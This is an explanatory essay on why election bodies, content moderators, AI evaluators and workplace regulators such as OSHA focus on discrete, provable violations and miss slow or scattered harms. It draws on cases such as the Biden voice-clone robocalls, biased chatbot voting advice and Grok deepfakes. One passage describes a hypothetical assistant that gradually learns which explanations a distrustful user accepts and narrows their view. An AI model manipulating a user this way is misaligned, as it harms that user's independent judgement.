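# Visible violations and diffuse harms: what election bodies, content moderators and AI evaluators catch and miss

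## What makes a harm visible or diffuse to an overseer

Election commissions, social media moderation teams and AI model testers all exist to stop other people from doing damage. Their work is easiest when the damage is an incident with a date, a culprit and a victim. But much damage builds up over months, or spreads so thinly over millions of people that no single person has much to complain about. Public health researchers and political scientists have studied this difference for decades, and writers on AI governance have recently begun to discuss it.

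On the evening of 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's Democratic presidential primary, a calling company placed 9,581 calls to likely Democratic voters, in which a cloned voice of President Biden told them to save their vote for November. The caller ID showed a number belonging to the household of a local Democratic organiser who knew nothing about the calls. The US telecommunications regulator, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), traced them back through three companies to Steve Kramer, a political consultant who had written the script and whose father had paid $150 for the recording. The FCC's *Forfeiture Order* (2024) imposed a $6 million penalty under a law against falsifying caller ID with intent to defraud or cause harm, which did not require the FCC to show that any voter had stayed at home.

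In the other case, the Dutch data protection regulator compared four well-known chatbots with Kieskompas and StemWijzer, two online tools that match voters to parties, about a week before the parliamentary election of 29 October 2025. According to the regulator's press release, *AP warns* (2025), the chatbots put one of the same two parties first in more than 56% of cases, whatever the user had asked, and one chatbot did so in over 80%. The University of Amsterdam's *Don't ask AI for election advice* (2025) notes that some parties hardly ever came up, even for a voter whose positions matched theirs perfectly. The regulator did not think the bias was deliberate and attributed it to the way the systems work, according to The Jakarta Post's *Don't ask AI how to vote, says Dutch watchdog* (2025). AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on algorithms and public values, estimated that about one in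 ten citizens were likely to ask AI for election advice. Because the regulator tested only the chatbots' answers, its results don't show how many people changed their vote, if any did.

### Four questions about a harm

A *legible harm* is one that an overseer can recognise as a separate event, with an identifiable act, actor and victim. A *diffuse harm* consists of many small effects spread over people, time or actors, none of which looks serious alone. Most real harms lie somewhere between, and four questions help to place them:

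- Did it happen as one event, or as a gradual change?
- Did one actor cause it, or many?
- Can anyone name the victims, or do they exist only as a statistic, a number of extra cases in a population?
- Did somebody break a rule, or was all the conduct lawful?

A single act that breaks a stated rule, and that an overseer can prove case by case, is a *discrete violation*.

The robocalls were a highly visible harm because they went out on one evening, at one man's request, to a list of phone numbers, in breach of a federal statute. Visibility gets a case opened, but it doesn't guarantee a conviction. *New Hampshire jury acquits consultant behind AI robocalls mimicking Biden* (Ramer, 2025) reports that Kramer was acquitted of state charges of voter suppression and impersonating a candidate, though he admitted orchestrating the message. The chatbot advice was diffuse in nearly every respect. Several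 products gave it over weeks of private conversations to voters nobody could identify, and it involved no deliberate act.

Other harms are visible on some of the questions and diffuse on the rest. In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) tested ten AI incidents against a set of reporting criteria to see which would trigger a response. In one incident, people used the chatbot Grok to make non-consensual deepfake images, at a peak of roughly 6,700 an hour. Each image had a particular victim and the tool was known, but the harm was diffuse because many people made the images and it accumulated across them. They estimated that a single image might score 2 or 3 on a five-point severity scale, and all the images together 4 or 5. The higher score is a judgement, though. When they applied the scale's numerical descriptors, no single category of harm scored above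 3, because the scale has no way of adding distress to loss of dignity.

A conversational assistant could cause harm that involves one product and one identifiable person but no reply that a reviewer would flag. In *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, Li, Jiang and Liu (2026) imagine a user who keeps asking whether a disagreement proves that other people cannot be trusted. Every reply is kind, plausible and within the rules. Over many sessions, the assistant learns which explanations the user accepts and offers more of them, until other readings of the disagreement become harder to consider. They present this as an illustration, not as evidence that it happens, and add that incidents and slow trajectories are two ways of examining risk that can overlap in the same case.

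The questions are worth keeping apart because they raise different practical problems. If the victims show up only in statistics, the overseer needs a survey or a comparison group. If many actors contribute to the harm, it needs some way to divide responsibility among them. If the conduct is lawful, the overseer may have no power to act, however well it measures the harm.

### Scott on legibility

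The word "legible" comes from the political scientist James Scott, who used it for the way states see the societies they govern. *The Trouble with the View from Above* (2010), his essay for the online magazine Cato Unbound, gives the example of a small road in Connecticut between Durham and Guilford. People in Durham call it the Guilford Road and people in Guilford call it the Durham Road, so each name tells them where it goes. But several other nearby towns also have a Durham Road, and an ambulance dispatcher needs a unique name, so the state calls it Route 77. The number lets a stranger find the right spot but doesn't indicate where the road goes. Scott argues that states did much the same with surnames, land, and weights and measures, simplifying what they governed until an outside official could record, tax and control it.

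What a measure leaves out can matter a great deal. Foresters in eighteenth-century Prussia and Saxony reduced the forest to one figure, the revenue its timber could yield each year. They left out fodder, medicinal bark, mushrooms, birds and insects. They then replanted the forest to suit that figure, with a single species of the same age in straight rows. For nearly a century the new forests produced timber steadily and cheaply. Then the soil that the old forest had built up ran out, and growth fell steeply after decades in which the officials' only measure had shown no problem.

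People also adapt to whatever officials count. France once taxed houses by their number of doors and windows, which assessors could count from the street to estimate a house's size. Peasants responded by building with as few openings as they could, and Scott argues that rural health suffered for generations as a result.

An oversight body's case file is a simplification of this kind. It typically has spaces for the date, act, suspect, victim and rule, and it is hard to open a case about a harm that lacks these details. Scott's historical examples are hand-picked, so they help explain how such a blind spot can arise, but not how common it is among modern overseers.

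*Perhaps Sometimes* (2010), by the economist Brad DeLong, offers a good reply to Scott. It uses the example of Flavius Apion, a landlord in the late Roman empire who kept armed men who beat his tenants. The emperor Justinian disapproved but could do little, not least because Apion also headed the imperial bureaucracy. A state offers no protection to people it cannot see. For diffuse harm, this point seems more useful than Scott's side of the argument. An overseer that misses a slow or scattered harm usually needs records of rates across a population over time, in addition to files on individual cases.

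### Three kinds of overseer, two ways of finding out

Election commissions organise or supervise voting, register voters and candidates, run or certify the count, and often hear complaints. Election observers from domestic civic groups or international missions watch the process and publish a judgement on it, but usually have no power to change the result.

Platform moderation teams apply a company's rules to what users post. Software flags or removes posts automatically, and human reviewers handle reports, appeals and doubtful cases. Each decision usually covers one post or one account.

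AI evaluation teams give a model tasks and score what it does, before or after its release. Some work inside the companies that build the models, others in government institutes or independent organisations. *Measuring What Matters* (2025), a review of ethics measures for AI, found that the available measures concentrated on a narrow set of principles and on hazards that were already well established.

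All of these bodies can learn of a problem through *complaint-driven oversight*, which responds to reports, or *active monitoring*, which samples conduct without waiting for a complaint. *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984), a paper on how the US Congress supervises federal agencies, called these "fire alarms" and "police patrols". It argued that fire alarms take less effort from Congress than police patrols, and that Congress can rely on them without neglecting oversight. This is one of several theories about overseers' incentives.

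An overseer that relies on complaints learns of a harm only if somebody notices it. In New Hampshire, the organiser whose number Kramer had used emailed the state's Department of Justice at 9:11 the next morning. A Dutch voter who asked a chatbot for voting advice could not have detected a tilt towards two parties from the single answer they received. A regulator found the tilt by putting many questions to several chatbots and comparing the results.

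A harm that is large in total but spread across many people can produce no complaints. *Beyond the individual* (2021), by the legal scholar Nathalie Smuha, gives two reasons. People often cannot tell that an AI system has harmed them, or cannot prove the link, which Smuha calls the knowledge gap problem. When they can tell, the harm to each person may be too small to justify a challenge, which she calls the threshold problem.

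However, patrols can miss diffuse harm, and complaints can help reveal it. A moderation team that checks a random sample of posts against the rules is monitoring actively, but it will still miss the combined effect of a thousand permissible posts on one reader. Li and colleagues warn against inferring from a clean sample of outputs that long use is safe. Complaints can expose a pattern if somebody pools them. In the stress test by Gomez and colleagues, deepfake images triggered escalation only after a rule for grouping incidents with a shared root cause allowed the testers to assess them together. Some harms are too diffuse or too private for anyone to report. For those, *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) recommends surveys of how common the harm is, along with data from the companies that run the systems.

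### Counting total harm

*Exposure* is how many people meet a source of harm, how often and for how long. *Effect per person* is the average change in an outcome that exposure causes in one person. *Total harm* is one multiplied by the other. With invented numbers, and exposure reduced to a simple count of people:

- 2,000 people × 5% risk = 100 people harmed
- 20,000,000 people × 0.01% risk = 2,000 people harmed

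Each person in the small group faces 500 times the risk of each person in the large group, but the large group has twenty times as many victims. The two groups would have the same number of victims if the risk in the large group were one in 200,000.

The epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose made this argument about disease in the 1980s. In one of his examples, Down's syndrome, mothers under 30 had the lowest individual risk but were so numerous that they accounted for 51% of affected births, while mothers of 40 and over accounted for about 13%. From such cases he drew what he called the prevention paradox, that a measure that brings a large benefit to a population may offer little to each person who takes part. *Algorithmic hyperindividualisation and the transformation of vulnerability in substance use prevention* points out that public support for such measures may be weak as a result.

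Walsh, Wallace and colleagues found this pattern in *How many future dementia cases would be missed*, where they followed a population sample for 29 years. Most dementia arose among people at normal risk, and most people at high risk never developed it. But the pattern depends on how risk is distributed. *Gains in life expectancy in the Australian population* notes, in discussing smoking, that concentrating on a high-risk group can be more efficient when that group produces most of the cases. Rose's arithmetic gives an overseer a reason to check the large group, but the overseer can't tell from it what the check will find.

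In real cases, the effect per person is usually the hard term to estimate. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) describes how its chatbot handles users in distress. Raicu, in *About Chatbot Psychosis*, quotes its estimate that about 0.07% of users active in a given week show possible signs of a mental health emergency related to psychosis or mania, and also cites the company's figure of 800 million weekly users. Together, these figures imply about 560,000 people a week, some of whom would have been ill without ever using ChatGPT. Gomez and colleagues cite the OpenAI figure as a case of interactions "producing population-level effects", but the figure doesn't establish an effect, because that requires comparing what happened with the exposure to what would have happened without it.

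Total harm and harm per use can also move in opposite directions. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* includes a case study on conversational AI and self-harm in which estimated harm rose between two periods, but use rose much faster, so estimated harm per use fell.

When an effect is very small, a slight error in estimating it can also change the total a lot. If the 0.01% in the invented example could be wrong by 0.01 percentage points in either direction, the total could be anywhere from zero to 4,000. Some losses may not be sums of individual effects. Smuha argues that people whom a biased facial recognition system never scans still have an interest in living in a society that treats its citizens equally. Multiplying exposure by effect per person leaves out that interest.

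### When attention to visible violations is a mistake

Even if diffuse harm is larger in total than the harm from visible violations, an overseer should not necessarily spend more time on it, because there may be no known way to reduce it. An overseer spends too much time on visible violations only if the last hour spent on them prevents less harm than that hour would if spent on diffuse harm.

Suppose a team has 1,000 hours to divide between the two invented groups. In the small group, the first 500 hours prevent 70 of the 100 cases, and the next 500 prevent only 10 more because the easy cases are gone. In the large group, every 500 hours prevent 20 of the 2,000 cases. The team prevents 80 cases if it spends all its time on the small group, 90 if it splits its time equally, and 40 if it spends all its time on the large group because that group has more cases.

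The comparison has to include offences that people don't commit because they expect to be caught. Kramer's fine may have deterred imitators, who would not appear in any case file. An enforcement office that finds few violations may be wasting its hours, or its presence may be the reason there are so few. Telling which requires an estimate of what would happen if the office cut back. The test also gives a harm the same weight whoever bears it. Someone who thinks it worse to expose 2,000 people to a 5% risk than to spread the same number of injuries over millions can give the concentrated cases extra weight, provided they say how much.

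## Why overseers concentrate on visible violations

Even diligent, competent overseers can keep concentrating on visible violations when their time would prevent more harm elsewhere. This has at least five causes: the information that reaches the overseer, the way managers measure staff, the need for proof, news coverage, and the interests that a wider inquiry would offend. Several usually operate together, but each leaves traces in an office's records, so a reviewer can check for them separately.

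### Complaints cost little, and some harms produce none

McCubbins and Schwartz were answering critics who saw how rarely Congress patrolled its agencies and concluded that it had lost control of them. Magazinnik, in *Introduction to the American Political Process*, a set of MIT lecture slides, breaks McCubbins and Schwartz's argument into three assumptions:

- Congress can choose between patrols, such as hearings and commissioned studies, and alarms from citizens and interest groups.
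- Members of Congress want to be re-elected, so they look for credit and avoid blame.
- Agencies act as agents of Congress.

Patrols take up members' time, and much of what they find matters to no constituent. A complaint comes from somebody who already cares about the problem, has done the work of finding it, and will be grateful if a member fixes it, so members prefer complaints. Since this sort of oversight takes them almost no effort and wins them credit, they have no reason to neglect it, and the agencies remain accountable.

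This account is shaky as a description of how Congress spends its time. *Keeping tabs on the executive* (Selin, 2023) found in an exploratory analysis that Congress oversees the executive far more often, and in more ways, than scholars had assumed. The account still seems right about incentives, which apply to any overseer with a small budget and a public to please.

The argument has a gap for diffuse harm, because someone must know that something is wrong before they can raise an alarm. Lupia and McCubbins (1994), in *Designing Bureaucratic Accountability*, modeled when a legislator can learn from an alarm. In their model, an agency proposes a policy change. An informed outsider, such as a lobbyist, tells the legislator that the change is better or worse for the legislator than the existing policy, and may be lying. With probability *v*, another source reveals the truth, and a lobbyist caught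 lying incurs a penalty *t*. The legislator can also spend resources to investigate directly before accepting or rejecting the proposal.

The expected penalty for a lie is *t* × *v*, which is 2 if *t* is 10 and *v* is 0.2. A lobbyist who would gain 1 by misleading the legislator tells the truth, and one who would gain 5 lies anyway. The legislator doesn't know which kind of lobbyist is talking, so a proposal described as "better" may still be much worse than the existing policy. But it can't be slightly worse, because nobody would risk the penalty for so little.

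Two other conditions help a legislator learn from alarms. The lobbyist may want roughly what the legislator wants, or someone with inside knowledge may have taken a visible and costly step. For example, an agency that spends heavily to propose a change probably has more than a trivial change in mind. Except in extreme cases, none of the four conditions is necessary or sufficient by itself, but a legislator learns nothing from alarms when none of them holds.

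Diffuse harms meet few of the conditions on this list. A person who has lost two dollars will not go to much trouble to report it. Confirming a claim about a rate across a population usually takes a study, so such claims are unlikely to be verified. Lupia and McCubbins suggest setting rival informants against each other, but they expect this to work best on issues that matter to many informed interests. Their model also starts with an outsider who already knows the truth, so when nobody has noticed the harm, the legislator has no message to assess.

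Complaints are also biased in a predictable way. *The Limits of Bureaucratic Efficiency* (2003) describes consumer complaints as perhaps the most common signal prompting an investigation. But Cameron and Gordon (2021), in *Fire Alarms and Democratic Accountability*, point out that clients complain when they are refused a benefit, but not when they are granted one by mistake. They compare this to students, who protest unexpectedly low grades but never unexpectedly high ones. An office that corrects only the errors people complain about will therefore fix wrongful refusals and miss benefits granted by mistake.

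Groups also differ in their ability to complain. *Bureaucratic Accountability for Regulatory Decisions* (Bawn, 1994) describes regulatory politics as a contest between an organised interest, such as polluters, and an unorganised one, such as the people who breathe their pollution. The organised interest has the expertise to understand a proposal and a reputation to protect, while the unorganised one must first work out what the proposal means.

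Hall and Miler, in *What Happens After the Alarm?*, studied such a contest. In late 1996 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed stricter limits on smog and soot. Hall and Miler interviewed 15 of the main lobbyists, six for the rule and nine against it, and asked how often they had contacted each of the 51 members of the House Commerce Committee or that member's staff. They then counted the arguments each member made to the EPA in hearings and letters.

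Industry made about twice as many contacts as the health and environmental groups. Both sides mostly contacted members who already agreed with them, and members who were contacted more made more arguments. Hall and Miler estimate that a sympathetic member would make about one argument for the rule with no contacts from the health groups, and almost four with 30 contacts. On the industry side, they estimate that 30 contacts raised the number of arguments from about 2.5 to about four. Each contact from the health groups therefore seems to have been at least as effective as one from industry, whose advantage came from making more of them. Industry contacted nine members 30 times or more, while the health groups contacted only one member more than 30 times.

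This was one unusually prominent dispute, and Hall and Miler did not test whether the arguments changed the EPA's position. The dispute also shows that an alarm can work for a diffuse harm. Asthmatic children and elderly people with heart and lung disease had organisations to speak for them, and President Clinton approved the rule in June 1997, but people who don't know they have been harmed have no such organisations.

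If an office concentrates on visible violations because of the information it receives, most of its cases will have begun with a complaint, and the same few organisations will keep appearing among the complainants. That alone proves little, since an office whose complaints caught every problem would show the same pattern. A reviewer also needs a random sample of the conduct the office oversees, or a survey of the people exposed to it. If either reveals a problem that doesn't appear in the complaint log, the office is missing that problem.

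### Rewards for work that managers can count

Some offices know about a slow harm and leave it alone because working on it doesn't help anyone's career. The standard model of this comes from the economics of pay. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) considers an employee with several duties, some of which the employer can measure well and others badly or not at all. One example is the dispute over paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to stop encouraging curiosity, creative thinking, and spoken and written expression, and to teach whatever the test covered instead.

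In the model, the employee decides how much effort *t* to put into each task. The employer sees measures of performance, μ(*t*) plus some random error, and pays a fixed wage plus a rate α for each unit of measured performance. The employee therefore chooses *t* to maximise

α · μ(*t*) − *C*(*t*),

which is the expected performance pay minus the personal cost of the effort. The benefit to the employer, *B*(*t*), appears nowhere in that expression. It influences the employee only as far as the measures happen to capture it. If the cost depends on total effort, a higher rate for one task makes effort on every other task a worse use of the employee's time.

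A small invented example shows the size of the effect. An investigator divides a 40-hour week between two tasks: closing individual cases, which take an hour each, and studying slow trends. Managers count closed cases but can't judge the trend work. The investigator enjoys both tasks but tires of each, so that the next hour of either is worth 40 points minus one point for every hour already spent on it. An hour on cases prevents 1 unit of harm and an hour on trends prevents 2. Managers then offer a bonus for each closed case:

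| Bonus per case (points) | Hours on cases | Hours on trends | Harm prevented (units) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 20 | 60 |
| 10 | 25 | 15 | 55 |
| 20 | 30 | 10 | 50 |
| 40 | 40 | 0 | 40 |

With a bonus of 10, the investigator stops moving hours at 25 on the task that earns the bonus and 15 on the other, because the next hour is then worth 25 points on either task (40 − 25 + 10, or 40 − 15). As the bonus rises from 0 to 40, the number of closed cases doubles, which would look excellent in the office's annual report, but the harm prevented falls by a third.

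The bonus causes a loss only if trend work prevents more harm per hour. If an hour of it prevented only half a unit, the bonus would reduce harm. The example also assumes a fixed week, so a bonus cannot make people work harder overall.

Holmstrom and Milgrom argue that the harder it is to measure one task, the weaker an employer should make the rewards for any other task that competes with it for the employee's attention. Sometimes a flat wage is best. If the tasks can be separated, they recommend giving the easily measured ones to one worker, with strong rewards, and the rest to another. This suggests that an oversight body should have a separate team for slow harms, so that work on case targets can't take up the team's time.

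The model's supporting evidence comes from private firms. A franchise owner's income, for example, depends heavily on how well the store does, while someone who manages an identical store for the company gets no performance pay. Few public investigators earn a commission, so applying the model to them means assuming that promotions, budgets and published targets have a similar effect. That seems plausible, and a reviewer can check it from timesheets. A target is a likely cause of low hours on unmeasured work if those hours fell after managers introduced it, but not if they were just as low beforehand.

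### Proof comes more easily for single acts

The FCC could penalise Steve Kramer for the New Hampshire robocalls without showing any effect on voters. An overseer pursuing a diffuse harm often has to show that people are worse off than they would otherwise have been, and that a particular actor caused the harm.

In civil cases, courts usually ask whether the defendant's conduct more likely than not caused the claimant's injury. If a pollutant raises the yearly rate of a disease from 10 to 12 cases per 100,000 people, two of every 12 patients would have stayed well without it, but nobody can tell which two. Each patient can show only a one-in-six chance that the pollutant was responsible, well below one half, so all 12 lose. With 60 million people exposed, the polluter causes 1,200 cases a year and compensates nobody. By this reasoning, a typical patient wins only if exposure more than doubles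 the risk, and some US courts have used that threshold in toxic exposure cases.

Claimants must also have standing, the right to bring a case, which in US federal courts requires a concrete injury. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), a credit agency had wrongly flagged 8,185 people as possible matches for names on a government list of terrorists and other serious criminals. The Supreme Court ruled that only the 1,853 people whose reports the agency had sent to outside businesses could seek damages over the inaccurate flags. The others had faced a risk that someone would see the false alert, but the Court did not count that risk as an injury for which they could claim damages.

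Courts have good reasons to demand strong proof before they punish someone, but legislators can spare an overseer much of this burden by letting it set a standard for everyone. The EPA, for example, could limit soot without naming a single patient. According to Hall and Miler, industry still disputed causation, bringing in toxicologists and epidemiologists who challenged the link between airborne particles of a particular size and worse health.

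The best evidence that proof is the obstacle is a case that the office opened and then abandoned. A reviewer should ask for the cases that lawyers advised against bringing, and read the reasons. If the office measured a harm but dropped the case because no individual could show causation, it has a problem of proof. An office with no such cases may never have investigated a harm far enough to run into that problem.

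### Disasters, scandals and named victims

Publicity gives officials another reason to concentrate on events. Brookings' *Congressional Oversight* (2016) recalls the political scientist Morris Fiorina's argument from the 1980s that members of Congress gain few votes from slow oversight work, and adds that responding to an alarm attracts headlines. Cameron and Gordon describe a related result from the theory of elections, in which a politician may do something popular while knowing that it won't work if voters can see the action but its consequences are delayed or obscure.

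Political scientists call a sudden event that pushes a problem up the agenda a *focusing event*. *Retrospective Congressional Oversight and the Dynamics of Legislative Influence over the Bureaucracy* (MacDonald and McGrath, 2016) mentions the 2010 explosion on the Deepwater Horizon oil rig, after which a House committee opened an investigation. Congressional oversight after the spill revealed that the agency in charge of offshore drilling had failed to balance raising revenue against safety, a failure that Congress could presumably have found before the explosion.

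Worse disasters attract both more coverage and more help, which makes it difficult to show that publicity itself drives the response. *News Droughts, News Floods, and U.S. Disaster Relief* (2007), by the economists Thomas Eisensee and David Strömberg, addressed this problem by examining what else was in the news during about 5,000 natural disasters around the world between 1968 and 2002. Disasters that coincided with the Olympic Games or another big story got less coverage on US television, and the US government was less likely to send relief. The Olympics have no bearing on how badly victims need help, so the coverage itself must have mattered. Coverage also depended on the type of disaster. A food shortage had to kill nearly 40,000 people to have the same chance of coverage as a volcanic eruption that killed one.

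Economists have since used the method widely, and the finding is persuasive for relief decisions that could have gone either way. It is less clear how far it applies to regulators. Elections also affect the timing of oversight, even when there has been no disaster. MacDonald and McGrath examined congressional hearings from 1946 to 2010 and found that they surged when one party gained control of both Congress and the presidency after divided government. They argue that committees were using the hearings to undo policies made under the previous president.

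Oversight can do some good, whatever prompts it. Feinstein argues in *Congress in the Administrative State* that congressional oversight significantly affects how agencies behave, even though Congress is not well designed to provide it.

The *identified-victim effect* is the tendency to care more about one known person than about people described only by statistics. In an experiment, Deborah Small, George Loewenstein and Paul Slovic (2007) paid people five dollars to complete a survey, then invited them to donate some of the money to a charity. People who read about Rokia, a seven-year-old girl in Mali, gave $2.38 on average. Those who read statistics about millions of hungry people gave $1.14, and those who read both gave $1.43.

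Later evidence for this effect is weak. A 2016 meta-analysis by Seyoung Lee and Thomas Feeley found an average correlation of only about 0.05, though it was larger when the appeal showed a photograph of a single poor child. In 2023 Maximilian Maier and colleagues repeated the Rokia experiment with about 1,000 people and found no effect. The original participants were also deciding whether to give away a few dollars, which is quite different from an inspector choosing cases. Other causes are therefore better first explanations for an office's neglect of statistical victims.

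A reviewer can test whether publicity influences an office by plotting the dates on which it opened inquiries against news coverage of the problem and an independent measure of how common the problem was. Inquiries that follow the coverage while the rate stays flat, or that lapse when reporters lose interest, suggest that the office is choosing what to investigate based on the news.

### Lawful, popular and powerful conduct

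Much diffuse harm comes from legal things that many people want, such as driving, cheap electricity or an entertaining app. An overseer that acts against them may have no rule to enforce, and it will annoy users as well as companies.

In the air quality dispute, contemporary reports put industry's spending on lobbying over the rule at more than $40 million. Hall and Miler found no sign that industry's campaign contributions moved its allies to speak up or its opponents to keep quiet, and members from districts with many manufacturing jobs were not significantly more active against the rule. Practical help from lobbyists did make a difference. They drafted questions for hearings and explained the research, and one described "panic calls" from congressional staff who needed something for their member to ask. If influence works like this, an overseer with its own researchers needs less help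 from industry.

The public's interest in clean air had less influence on members. Those inclined to attack the rule toned down their criticism if their district was heavily polluted, but supporters from polluted districts argued no harder for the rule than supporters from cleaner ones.

Politicians may control how an agency enforces the law without changing the law itself. MacDonald and McGrath describe how enforcement of equal employment law fell drastically after a Reagan appointee took over the general counsel's office at the responsible agency and told staff to do less. Congress had not changed the agency's powers, and the agency had not changed its formal rules on enforcement.

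A reviewer should read the overseer's legal mandate and also look for instructions from above, vetoed inquiries, or budget cuts that followed an investigation of somebody important. The most telling comparison is between two harms that the overseer had measured equally well and could have proved equally well. If it pursued the one a small firm caused and dropped the one a large employer caused, the reason is probably political. Some restraint is proper, though, because legislators decide which conduct is lawful, and an official who punishes people for lawful conduct oversteps their authority.

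### Cannot see, cannot prove, not rewarded, not permitted

Someone who has to fix an oversight office can group these causes into four diagnoses. Suppose a shopping app adds a badly explained fee that costs each of 10 million customers three dollars a year, and the consumer regulator has done nothing about it.

The regulator may be unable to see the harm because no customer has complained about three dollars and nobody has checked a sample of bills. The remedy is to start sampling bills.

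Or the overseer has the bills but cannot prove its case, because its lawyers doubt that any one customer can show that the wording misled them. More bills won't help, but it could run an experiment comparing how customers respond to the current wording and to clear wording, or ask for a rule that lets it act on the average effect.

Even when the evidence and the law are adequate, an office may not reward work on diffuse harms. If it expects each investigator to close 50 cases a year, a two-year case would still count as only one closure. Managers then need to change the closure targets or give the case to people who don't have them.

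Finally, the regulator may not be allowed to act, because the fee is legal or because a minister has asked it to leave the company alone. Only changing the law or better protecting the regulator's independence can fix this.

Staff who would get no credit for finding a slow harm tend not to look for it, so to outsiders their office seems unable to detect it. A reviewer can tell whether the office lacks incentive or data by finding out whether anyone ever asked for the data, or by providing it and watching what the office does with it. It also makes sense to check whether the regulator is allowed to act before paying for a monitoring system whose results it can't use. Even if it isn't allowed to act, the monitoring may be worth buying, since published figures sometimes persuade a legislature to change the law.

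## What regulators of workplaces, medicines, air and banks caught and missed

Regulators of workplaces, medicines, air and banks dealt with slow and scattered harm long before anyone evaluated an AI model, and researchers have had time to measure how well they did, with mixed results. The US workplace safety agency has spent most of its effort on accidents, though disease kills far more workers. The US drug regulator let a popular painkiller stay on sale for more than five years while it was causing heart attacks. But US air quality rules have cut a kind of pollution whose individual victims nobody can identify. Since the 2008 crisis, bank supervisors have also tested whether many banks could survive the same shock at once, though the results are less certain.

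### Workplaces: accidents and slow disease

Congress passed the Occupational Safety and Health Act in 1970, and the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) opened in April 1971 with a duty to prevent both injury and illness. Its first citation was for a health hazard. According to the Center for Public Integrity, a non-profit news organisation, OSHA cited Allied Chemical that May for letting mercury pool on the floors of a chlorine plant in West Virginia.

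Most of OSHA's early rules concerned accidents, though. In *Bureaucracy* (1989), the political scientist James Q. Wilson argued that the agency wrote safety rules because its staff knew how to write them. When a worker falls from a platform and breaks a leg, the cause is a missing railing, anyone can add up the hospital bill and lost wages, and the rule to write is obvious. But when a worker develops cancer fifteen years after starting at a chemical plant, experts will disagree about the cause and the cost, and so about what the rule should be.

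Nichols and Zeckhauser add a more mundane reason in *Government comes to the workplace*, an assessment of OSHA's first six years. OSHA inherited its initial focus on accidents. Within a month of opening, it adopted about 4,400 interim standards from existing federal regulations and voluntary codes. Virtually all of them concerned safety, because committees made up mostly of safety experts had written the voluntary codes.

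*Liberalism at Work*, Charles Noble's 1986 history of OSHA, reports that the agency took almost three years on average to write a health standard. OSHA adopted only 15 major health standards between 1971 and 1984, when workplaces were using about 2,000 known or suspected carcinogens. Over the same period, health hazards never accounted for more than 20% of inspections.

The share is lower now. These are the figures in OSHA's budget request for 2027, where the state programmes are those that enforce workplace rules in place of the federal agency:

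| Fiscal year | Safety inspections | Health inspections | Health share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal, 2025 | 25,257 | 5,026 | 17% |
| Federal, 2026 (planned) | 18,769 | 2,086 | 10% |
| Federal, 2027 (planned) | 19,836 | 2,204 | 10% |
| State programmes, 2025 | 28,737 | 9,598 | 25% |

Wilson's explanation doesn't easily account for the states' higher share. Cancer is as hard to trace in a state with its own programme as anywhere else, yet state inspectors spend a quarter of their visits on health. Some of the gap may come from differences in local industry, but some probably comes from the states' choices about what to inspect.

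### How many workers die of each

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *National Census of Fatal Occupational Injuries in 2024* (2026) recorded 5,070 deaths from injuries at work. The AFL-CIO, the largest US federation of unions, estimates that another 135,000 workers a year die of occupational disease, according to Georgetown University's *Kalmanovitz practitioner fellow Debbie Berkowitz Quoted in AFL-CIO Report*. That is about 27 deaths from disease for each death from injury.

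Officials count injury deaths one by one, but researchers have to calculate disease deaths. They estimate what fraction of, say, lung cancer would not have occurred without a particular exposure at work, and apply it to all lung cancer deaths. *Global-, regional- and country-level estimates of the work-related burden of diseases* (Takala, Hämäläinen and colleagues, 2024) does this for 120 pairs of exposures and outcomes. It estimates that work caused 2.58 million deaths from disease and 0.32 million from injury worldwide in 2019. In high-income countries, injuries made up 3% of the total. *Global and regional burden of disease and injury in 2016* (Driscoll, 2020) uses a narrower set of risks and attributes 1.53 million deaths to work, including injuries.

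So estimates of the total can differ by a factor of nearly two, but it is much more certain that disease kills more workers than injuries do. Even if the AFL-CIO's figure were five times too high, disease would still kill 27,000 American workers a year, more than five times as many as injuries.

This doesn't settle whether OSHA should move its inspectors. Many of the people now dying of occupational cancer breathed in the cause decades ago, and no inspection can help them. The decision depends on how much disease today's exposures will cause, which is harder to estimate. Success in preventing cancer also takes a long time to show. The Department of Labor (2024) announced that fewer workers were dying in trench collapses and falls, where OSHA had concentrated its enforcement. An equally successful campaign against a carcinogen might not show up in death rates until the 2040s, and its effect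 would be hard to separate from changes in smoking and medical care.

Nichols and Zeckhauser gave a reason to focus on health that doesn't depend on the totals. Workers can often see that a job is dangerous, and they demand higher pay for it. But even an observant worker would probably not notice that a substance raised the risk of lung cancer twenty years later by one percentage point. Compensation schemes also charge employers for much of the cost of accidents but for very few illnesses. A regulator can therefore do more good on disease, because workers and insurers are already doing less about it. Nichols and Zeckhauser concluded that OSHA had focused on the wrong problem. They also thought detailed regulation was the wrong tool, and expected it to waste even more money on health than it had on safety.

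### Which diagnosis fits OSHA

In 2025, OSHA made 54% of its inspections in response to complaints, accidents, referrals and similar prompts, and in its budget request it expects that share to reach 70–80% in 2027. In *osha*, an essay for the television series Frontline, Weil (2003) explains that relying on complaints steers inspectors towards unionised workplaces, where workers are more likely to use their right to complain but safety practices are often better already. Weil also found that inspections had a substantial effect on employers OSHA had not visited before, but little effect at large sites it visited repeatedly.

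OSHA did learn of one slow-developing disease quickly. In January 1974 the B. F. Goodrich Company reported that several workers at its plastics factory in Louisville, Kentucky, had died of angiosarcoma, a liver cancer, and that all had worked with vinyl chloride gas. Page and Munsing note in *Occupational Health and the Federal Government* that four people at this one factory had died of it in five years, when the whole country averaged about 21 deaths a year. OSHA responded with its first strong health rule, which limited the gas to one part per million. Angiosarcoma is so rare that four cases stood out, whereas four extra cases of lung cancer would probably have gone unnoticed.

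What regulators are rewarded for also seems to affect what they catch. OSHA's enforcement targets cover how quickly staff respond to deaths and complaints and how many inspections they make, but not workers' exposure to harmful substances. To discourage inspectors from rushing, OSHA has introduced a score that gives more credit for complex inspections. In 2025 it beat its target on that score by 39% but still missed its target for health inspections by a fifth, while falling only 57 short of its target for safety inspections.

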